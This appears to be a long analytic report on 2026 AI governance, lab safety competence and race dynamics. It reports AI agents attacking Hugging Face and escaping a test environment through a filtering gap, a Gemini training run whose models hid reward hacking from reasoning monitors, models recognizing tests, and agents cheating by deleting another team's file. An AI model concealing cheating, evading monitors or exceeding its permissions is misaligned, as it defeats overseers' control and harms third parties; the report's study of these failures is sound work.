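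The correction was small, however. Companies can decline to take part in the testing, and some of the benchmarks will stay secret, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). The White House called the companies in for 4 August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Even then, the agenda was how to measure AI models' hacking abilities, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026).

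The government used much more force against Anthropic in June. After reports that users had got past the safeguards on two of its newest models, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to them. Anthropic had to take both models offline for everyone. So the US government can stop a leading company from offering a model when it sees a threat to national security. The episode also supports Barnett's worry about clumsy rules, because an order about foreign access cut off Americans too. Anthropic and OpenAI have both complained that the government's approach to safety reviews is inconsistent.

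### Whether these measures are adequate

None of these measures sets a level of risk above which a developer must stop. The vetoed SB 1047 came closest, because it would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 requires a company to follow a safety plan that the company writes itself.

Trump's framework has a different gap. It covers models that a company is about to release, but the models that attacked Hugging Face included unreleased ones that OpenAI was still testing. A government review 30 days before release would have come too late. Borelli, who supports the Trump administration and opposes a ban on AI development, wants the order to cover systems that companies use only internally. He also wants companies to be legally required to report incidents to the federal government. Since a sympathetic Republican is asking for both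 changes, they probably aren't politically impossible, but the administration had not adopted them when he wrote.

The government may also lack the people to do more. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main federal agency for protecting civilian networks, had no visible part in the administration's latest AI security project. This problem of competence would remain even if Trump settled on strict safeguards.

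There has been a little progress on deception, the subject of Barnett's forecast. California's SB 53 counts it as a critical incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, except in tests designed to provoke such behavior. A developer may therefore have to report deception it happens to find, but the law doesn't set out tests for finding it. This falls short of what Barnett predicted, though his forecast runs to 2035.

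Whether even the rules Barnett predicted would be adequate depends on how hard alignment is. He acknowledged that it might be so hard that no normal amount of regulation would be enough and only a worldwide pause would work, but he saw no strong evidence for this. One critic, who thought catastrophe was the default outcome of building AGI, replied that Barnett had the burden of proof backwards. The critic also found it worrying that a moratorium had not been under consideration at the British summit. The two could agree about which laws governments will pass and still disagree about whether those laws would prevent a catastrophe.

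They would also need to agree about timing. If the chance of getting Barnett's rules were the same every year from late 2023 until 2035, his 60–90% would imply only a 15–34% chance of getting them in any two-year period. Barnett expected governments to move faster as AI became more capable, which would raise the figures for the next two years. But Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. On that forecast, the United States could adopt everything Barnett predicted by 2034 and still be several years too late.

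## Whether AI companies can carry out their own precautions

If superintelligence arrives before strict laws do, safety will depend mostly on AI companies' voluntary precautions. Much of the argument about these companies concerns their motives, but a company that sincerely wanted to be careful could still fail because its staff ran the wrong tests, misread the results or broke a safeguard without noticing. Such mistakes are less likely at a company with greater operational adequacy.

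### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022) describes what an operationally adequate project would look like. He wrote it in 2017. MIRI's staff wanted to publish it for years but never produced a revision they were happy with, so they released it almost unedited in May 2022. It gives several levels for each dimension, starting with "token", "improving" and "adequate".

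MIRI had a particular plan in mind. A careful project would reach AGI first, build a system with only the abilities it needed for a few science and engineering tasks, and use it to end the period in which other projects could cause a catastrophe. This is why secrecy and a lead over competitors matter so much in the list:

- Trustworthy command is about who controls the project, legally and in practice. Even the token level rules out leaders who oppose the very idea of aligning AGI. Yudkowsky's example was Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he believed expected AGI to be friendly automatically.
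- Research closure is the ability to keep discoveries within a trusted group. At the token level, researchers can decline to publish a dangerous idea, at some personal cost. At the improving level, an inner circle understands why some ideas must stay secret and can discuss them freely.
- Strong operational security stops thieves from copying the AI. At the token level, strangers can't wander through the building. At the improving level, your little brother can't steal the code. At the adequate level, a major government can't quietly steal it without unusual effort, because the AI runs in a guarded room on computers with no outside connection.
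- Common good commitment starts with leaders who don't openly praise dictatorship on condition that they get to be the dictator. Adequate leaders aim in the long run for something like what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. They are also humble enough not to do everything that seems to them like a good idea.
- Alignment mindset starts with a few leaders who vaguely understand that AIs don't automatically do what the boss wants. At the improving level, the safety team's work is neither obvious nor wrong. An adequate project has a technical leader who can invent deep new safety measures and has the authority to impose them. Its staff also write down the assumptions that safety rests on and keep checking whether they are true.
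- Requisite resources are the money, talent and computing power to stay ahead. Yudkowsky thought OpenAI had a token level in 2017. An adequate project would be two years ahead of everyone else, which would give it time to spend on safety.

MIRI wrote in 2017 that no existing project met all of its conditions, though it could see ways for one to meet them. Yudkowsky considered DeepMind the obvious candidate on resources, but thought it would have to keep more of its research secret. He expected alignment mindset to be the hardest condition to meet, because people who lack it can't tell who has it. He thought a project could realistically get it only by trusting him or Soares, or perhaps Christiano. That condition is therefore a poor test of a company's competence, since anyone who disagrees with Yudkowsky about alignment will probably fail it.

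Listing assumptions is much easier than finding out whether they are true, but outsiders can at least see whether a company has listed them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this fairly well. Its case that misaligned models pose little risk consists of eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. The report also lists ways Anthropic could be wrong. For example, the models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

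No AI company today has anything close to a two-year lead. Security now also requires companies to contain their own AI agents, which Yudkowsky's levels barely cover because they are about keeping thieves out. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to contain its agents, and they attacked Hugging Face.

### Google's training error

Most advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. If training punishes a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing about it, as OpenAI researchers showed in an experiment published in March 2025.

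Google later made the same mistake by accident. As Dragan and Popa explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts had reached the model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analyzed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

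| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the process that assigned penalties, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

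A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If the model cheated 100 times in a batch of tasks at the start, and the 26% rise means it cheated 126 times in a similar batch at the end, the number of cheats it left out of its reasoning would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80. Anyone who counted only the cheats it mentioned would have concluded that cheating had fallen by about 10%, when it had risen by 26%.

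This was a basic error, because the danger was already publicly known and Google's own approach is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. But the company measured the damage with a sensible comparison and published the result, which outsiders would have found very hard to discover.

Google's Gemini 4 report runs to more than 90 pages, but the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The report appeared weeks later, and one AI governance expert called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

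However, a company can only report what it knows how to measure. Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control the content of its written reasoning better than any current model can. A model with this ability could more easily hide its plans from anyone reading its reasoning. Nobody knew about the ability when Google released the model, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

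Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, and METR has reviewed parts of them. In February 2026 the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model already scored near the maximum on most tests of autonomy.

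In May METR (2026) concluded that this evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and the survey was so small that it would have been weak evidence even without that mistake. If 17% of all staff would have answered "yes", there would still be about a 5% chance that 16 randomly chosen employees all answered "no" (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

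The August report had a more important problem. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

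The number two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. Cotra explains that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. METR thought Anthropic's models of 15 July might already have crossed this threshold.

Anthropic's staff had measured the speed-up reasonably well, and the private version described their uncertainty, so this doesn't look like a simple failure of competence. The public version left out most of that uncertainty, and outsiders can't tell whether this was due to careless editing or reluctance to announce that the company was so close to its own limit.

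Anthropic's position then changed quickly. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra argued that it already had. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed, so it didn't quite concede that METR was right about the July models. If METR was right, the public learned of the crossing almost four months late, a delay that could be very harmful in a fast takeoff.

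Anthropic's August report also disclosed a worse lapse. According to a cybersecurity blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one of the automated filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier. In the same report, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complained that the company several times conceded versions of his objections but left its conclusions unchanged.

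Outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, and the company then extended the monitoring.

### How much outsiders can check

METR could correct Anthropic only because Anthropic let it see private data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. It did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions.

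The terms were better for the study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, because METR could at least tell readers where Anthropic had removed something. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the extensive redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other labs go faster.

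Yudkowsky's standards conflict here. A project with good research closure would hide this kind of information from its rivals, but doing so would make it harder for outsiders to confirm that the project is adequate in other respects. One way around this is to show the evidence to people who have the power to act on it and no reason to share it with competitors. Mowshowitz, who would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having despite them, suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

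Independent graders have tried to compare companies using public information. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against racing to superintelligence, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which includes having a credible plan to control AI at or above human level. That grade partly reflects how hard the panel thinks the problem is, not only how well companies do their work.

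*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) reports on a newer scorecard of how models behave, which the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It tests models in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. In one, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

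Such a wide gap suggests that skill and effort make a big difference to this kind of misbehavior, and that some companies can make it rare. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) gives the usual reason for caring about small cheats in its title. Honesty on small tasks is weaker evidence of honesty on large ones. A model might behave well because it has detected that it is being tested, and the tracker covers mistakes that a grader can recognize, which may not be the ones that matter in a superintelligence.

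### Whether companies catch errors in time

A pessimist can fairly say that none of these problems was hard. The companies penalized reasoning after a published warning against it, miscounted a survey of 16 people and overlooked a gap in a filter for eleven months. Aligning a superintelligence will probably be much harder, and people won't get to correct a mistake that lets it take control.

A moderate can reply that large organizations always make mistakes, and that people know about these because the companies disclosed them or let reviewers look for them. A company that never looked would have a cleaner public record, so the number of errors a company admits is a poor measure of its competence.

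A more useful measure is how often an error gets past every safeguard unnoticed. Suppose a project makes ten serious errors and has a 90% chance of catching each one in time. Its chance of catching all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a second, independent safeguard also catches 90% of errors, each error has a 1% chance of getting past both, and the chance of catching all ten rises to about 90%. So a moderate doesn't need to believe that companies are nearly perfect, as long as their safeguards fail independently.

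Google's error gives reason to doubt that assumption. The penalty was meant to discourage cheating, and reading the model's reasoning was meant to reveal any cheating that remained. But a mistake in applying the penalty also weakened the second safeguard. If failures like this are common, adding more safeguards will help less than the calculation suggests.

The most direct evidence that could help decide between the two readings is whether companies find errors before or after they matter. Google's mistake did limited damage in the run it analyzed because that run never fed into a product. Anthropic found the gap in its filter only after eleven months, and the Hugging Face attack had already reached another company's systems by the time it was discovered. These late discoveries favor the pessimists, although neither case led to a known catastrophe. Repeating an error after publishing the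 lesson would also count against a company.

Independent reviews could give a rough estimate of how many errors nobody has found. Suppose a company's staff find 20 errors and outside reviewers, working separately, find 10. If five errors are on both lists, the staff caught half of what the reviewers found, so they probably caught about half of all the errors. That puts the total at about 40. The two lists together contain 25, so about 15 remain. If nine errors were on both lists, only about one would remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The method underestimates the number of remaining errors when some are especially hard to find, and a model that deliberately hides its misbehavior would produce such errors.

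A company can test its ability to find hidden errors by planting some. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a secret goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only send the model questions and read its answers, without seeing its inner workings or training data. This is encouraging about what a company's own staff might catch, but less so about what outside reviewers might. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models in its study of Anthropic's acceleration.

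## Whether AI companies would slow down

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its models still has to decide whether to stop while it looks for a fix. Many people at the leading companies say they would like to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signers said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

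If competition is what keeps AI companies from slowing down, they have a coordination problem that a verifiable agreement might solve. If competition is mainly an excuse, they would probably find another reason to continue even if their rivals stopped.

### Miller's prisoner's dilemma

James Miller described the problem using the American and Chinese militaries, in a passage that Muehlhauser quoted in *Elites and AI*. Each can build superhuman AI slowly or quickly, and going slowly makes it less likely that the AI destroys humanity. If the US knows that China will go slowly, it may hurry anyway, accepting more danger for a much better chance of being first. If it expects China to hurry, it may hurry too, to keep China from winning. China reasons the same way, so both hurry, although both would prefer that neither did. The employees' complaint describes the same problem among companies.

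Miller also explained why the risk of extinction might not deter private investors. In his analogy, a racehorse's odds look too poor to justify a bet, until the bettor reads in the small print that the world will end if the horse loses. The bettor should then bet everything, because money will only matter if the horse wins.

This works for someone buying a few shares in an AI company, because one small bet has almost no effect on the race. It works much less well for a chief executive, whose decisions change the odds that the world ends. Anna Salamon, then a MIRI researcher, made much the same point as Sinick in that collection. Nobody would profit from an AI that kills everyone, whereas somebody would have profited if Germany had got the atomic bomb first.

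### A model of the race

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first AI. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

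A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity, e, runs from 0, when teams don't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. At µ = 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains an advantage equal to the gap in ability between the worst and best possible teams.

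Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to that team, so it gains εse/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

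se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, x, and for teams that know everyone's. In the second case, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second-best team.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en |
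| Only its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if µ < en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ < e |

Safety can't go above 1, and the risk keeps falling as µ rises past these limits. At µ = 1, the model gives these risks:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.1 | Five teams, e = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
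| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 39% | 40% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

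The three researchers were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. In 2013 they thought real teams were close to this situation, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies have a much better idea now, and if the model is right, that knowledge alone has made the race more dangerous.

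It is less clear whether companies should tell each other about their progress, as OpenAI and Anthropic began to do in November with their data on prediction error. With two teams and e = 0.1, going from private to public knowledge cuts the risk from 39% to 10%, but with e = 1 and µ = 2, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%. Publishing therefore reduces the risk when rivals don't much mind losing to each other, but can increase it when they mind a lot.

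### Whether a disaster is worse than losing

The most doubtful assumption is in the e = 1 columns, where a disaster is no worse for a team than losing. If the disaster is human extinction, a chief executive with e = 1 would be indifferent between dying along with everyone else and watching a competitor succeed. It is hard to believe that many executives feel this way. A value of 0.1, which makes a disaster ten times as bad as losing, seems more reasonable and might still be too high.

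Lower enmity reduces the risk a lot in two of the three cases, but it helps less when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the teams' scores are close together, so a team can overtake many possible rivals by cutting safety slightly. Mild rivalry can therefore be dangerous even among people who dread a disaster. The model excludes enmity values (e) above 1, which would describe a team that preferred a disaster to a rival's victory.

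A philosophy teacher tested the same assumption with a simpler game in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, written in 2026. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that works, D the cost of a disaster, and q the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, both get 0. If your rival holds back and you build, you can expect (1 − q)W − qD. Holding back is better than this when

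q > W/(W + D)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% risk of disaster. Above it, the race is a stag hunt, and each side would hold back if it were sure the other would. The formula doesn't include how bad losing would be, so fear of a hostile winner can't by itself turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The essay points out that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

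One reader objected that the people in charge might value winning far more than this suggests. A leader who would otherwise die of old age might hope that superintelligence will let him live almost forever. If W equals D, the threshold rises to 50%. The teacher agreed that company heads might think this way but doubted that many government officials do.

It is harder for a company to trust several rivals to hold back than to trust one. If it has four competitors and is 90% confident that each will hold back, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, assuming their decisions are independent.

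Both models also leave out things that probably make real companies more careful. Second place in today's AI market is worth a great deal, and customers pay for AI models that don't delete their files. Many precautions are also fairly cheap. OpenAI estimated in August that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. A pause, however, stops all progress on the paused work.

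### "If we don't, someone worse will"

People at Anthropic have another reason not to stop, which Fortune described as the theory that no rival will act as responsibly, so Anthropic should reach powerful AI first. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarizes Scott Alexander's related objection to a slowdown, that pressure from people worried about safety would mostly discourage the most careful companies and the reckless ones would win.

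Invented numbers can illustrate when it makes sense for a careful company to stay in the race. Suppose its AI would carry a 20% risk of disaster and its rival's a 40% risk, and each company is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 30%, and it rises to 40% if the careful company drops out. But suppose competition also makes both companies hurry, adding 15 percentage points to each one's risk. The overall risk is then 45%, and the careful company would reduce it to 40% by leaving. A company can measure its own carefulness to some extent, but it has no good way to tell how much its presence speeds up its rivals.

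Anthropic answers that its presence makes rivals more careful. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said the company had tried to create a "race to the top" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially and by getting companies to compete on safety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was the main example.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023, sorted models by how dangerous their abilities were and set stricter safeguards for each level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment, even if it had to do so alone, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

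Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026. Firstpost quotes the company as saying it would no longer keep its commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when its safety measures were inadequate for their abilities. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a published safety plan. Anthropic describes the plan's targets as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" rather than hard commitments. The company also began publishing the risk reports that METR later reviewed.

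Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that stronger models were out before they ended.
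- The US government had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway in federal policy.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Firstpost adds that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition".

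The difficulty of measuring thresholds reflects a failure of competence, and not only Anthropic's. The point about security is also true, but it is a strange reason to drop a promise to pause, because the old policy required Anthropic not to build a model it couldn't make safe. Once Anthropic saw that keeping the promise might mean stopping for a long time while others went on, it changed the promise before it reached those levels. This is roughly what the race model predicts. It also makes any future promise to pause less credible, unless someone outside the company can enforce it.

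In Anthropic's favor, it made the change openly. It said it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose. The policy had also led Anthropic to build better filters to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. So there was a kind of race to the top, for precautions that a company could take without falling behind.

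In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. He asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

Anthropic still asks for a pause that everyone would join. According to Axios, on 4 June it became the first leading company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Five days later it released its Fable 5 model to the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that within a single fortnight both companies had called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public. A company in a stag hunt could do all this without hypocrisy, since it would want everyone to stop but would keep going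 until they did. A company that only wanted to look responsible would act the same way, because asking for an agreement carries little risk when nobody expects one.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had made a similar promise. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 allowed further development only of models whose risk, after safeguards, was "high" or lower. Under the April 2025 version, the company is to halt development of a model that reaches the top level, "Critical", until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused twice in 2026. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant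 to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards. OpenAI used the time to seal off its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run and many other jobs involving Astra were still on hold when it published the post, although smaller-scale training continued.

OpenAI said the new security standards had caused great cost and delay. The delay to its products can't have been very long, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. That day, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, and that rivals might be hard to persuade. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position may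 lose less than usual by pausing training if it can use some of the freed computers to serve customers.

The second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September, an agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the filtering of its test environment and used it to reach a public chatbot on the internet. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in within another three. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its own *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It abandoned the run in which the agent had escaped and planned to start a new one with more alignment work. ChatGPT and the company's other public services ran as normal.

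During this pause OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Anthropic paused some of its work after its models escaped from tests. According to 北京商报, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

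These pauses are better evidence than any statement, because OpenAI gave something up to make them and no law required them. The company reacted faster to the September incident than to the July attack, even though the September incident was less serious. Still, both pauses came after its agents had got out, and OpenAI was free to decide when it had done enough.

### The resignations and the November statement

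Some people inside the companies thought this was far too little. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, accused them of concentrating on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Giving up the equity is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

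Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the dangers. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that it also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had removed the promise to pause from that policy seven months earlier. Having stronger safeguards than its rivals does not answer Coxon's charge that all the companies are going too fast.

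By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). Its claim about slowing down had some basis, since the second pause had only just ended. Robinson's job gave him a good view of how the company handled evidence of risk, so his complaint deserves more weight than an ordinary employee's. But two resignations don't show what the thousands of people who stayed think. Many of them worry too, and many own shares.

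On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety helped launch a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The statement's main charge, quoted in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), is that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could escape human control "yet races to build it first". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers also said Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, had dropped its promise to pause, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

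More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including Nobel and Turing Award winners. The signers want different things, so the number is less informative than it looks. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible, both signed. Slowing Anthropic down was presumably not Verdon's reason for signing. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, describes the danger they agree on as a company that believes its own dominance is good for everyone.

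Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center. The share sale makes that vision harder to carry out. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. Its prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but they may still object to a year without a new model.

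### From weeks to years

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days altogether. Even if every company stopped completely for 25 days each year, a two-year takeoff would last only about seven weeks longer. The direct effect of OpenAI's pauses on the risk is therefore small, and they matter mainly as a sign of what companies might do later.

They are a fairly weak sign. Suppose you thought there was a 30% chance that a company like OpenAI would accept a pause of many months on its own. A company willing to do that would almost certainly have paused briefly after these incidents, say with 95% probability. But a company unwilling to do it might easily have paused too, since its agents had just attacked other businesses and it needed to fix the hole. If you put that at 70%, your 30% should rise to

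(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 37%.

A company's willingness to pause also doesn't have to fall smoothly as the pause gets longer. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of its lead, while a six-month pause puts it three months behind. If the pause lasts more than three months, the company loses its lead, and it may also lose customers, staff and its reason for thinking that a careful company will build superintelligence first.

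OpenAI could also expect its short pauses to end, because it knew what it wanted to fix and its own engineers could fix it. A company that stopped until alignment was ready would not know when it could resume, because nobody knows how much work remains or what evidence would show that it is finished. A company that would readily pause to fix a known problem might therefore refuse an open-ended pause of the same expected length.

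Holding back a finished model is closer to the sacrifice that a long pause would require, since customers would have paid to use the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April, and OpenAI did it with GPT-6.1 Astra. But Anthropic had a powerful new model on general sale about two months after it announced Mythos. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December, when the model cheated in under 1% of Gray Swan's tests. If the delay helped produce a better-behaved model, OpenAI may well have gained commercially from waiting. These cases support Christiano's view that developers can reduce the risk by slowing down where necessary, at least when the delay is short and the product improves.

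A much stronger sign would be a company that stayed paused after a rival had overtaken it, even with investors complaining and no fix in sight. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did this in 2026. The companies say that only competition stops them from slowing down, which implies that they would accept a much longer pause if their rivals verifiably joined it. Nobody can test that until somebody offers them such an agreement, which would have to cover both American and Chinese companies.

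## Whether rival states could agree to slow down

An agreement that binds both American and Chinese companies would have to come from their governments. It would need to specify the activity it limits, let each side check on the other, and ensure that a country would lose more than it gained by cheating. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" doesn't specify an activity, so no inspector could tell when a country had broken it.

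Governments could limit how many chips a company uses, what research it does, or how capable its models become. Chips are the easiest to check because they are physical objects that somebody made and sold. Research is much harder to check because two people can improve an algorithm at a whiteboard. A limit on capability would address the danger most directly, but inspectors would have to rely on tests, and a model might detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability.

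### Checking chips and data centers

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations. A country can use some on its own, such as studying satellite images or another country's electricity use. Others require permission to send inspectors into data centers or chip factories. The rest depend on special hardware, such as chips that report their own location.

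Counting AI chips looks feasible because so few companies make them. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Its records would show where most of those were first shipped. The largest data centers are also hard to hide, because each can use as much electricity as a power plant produces.

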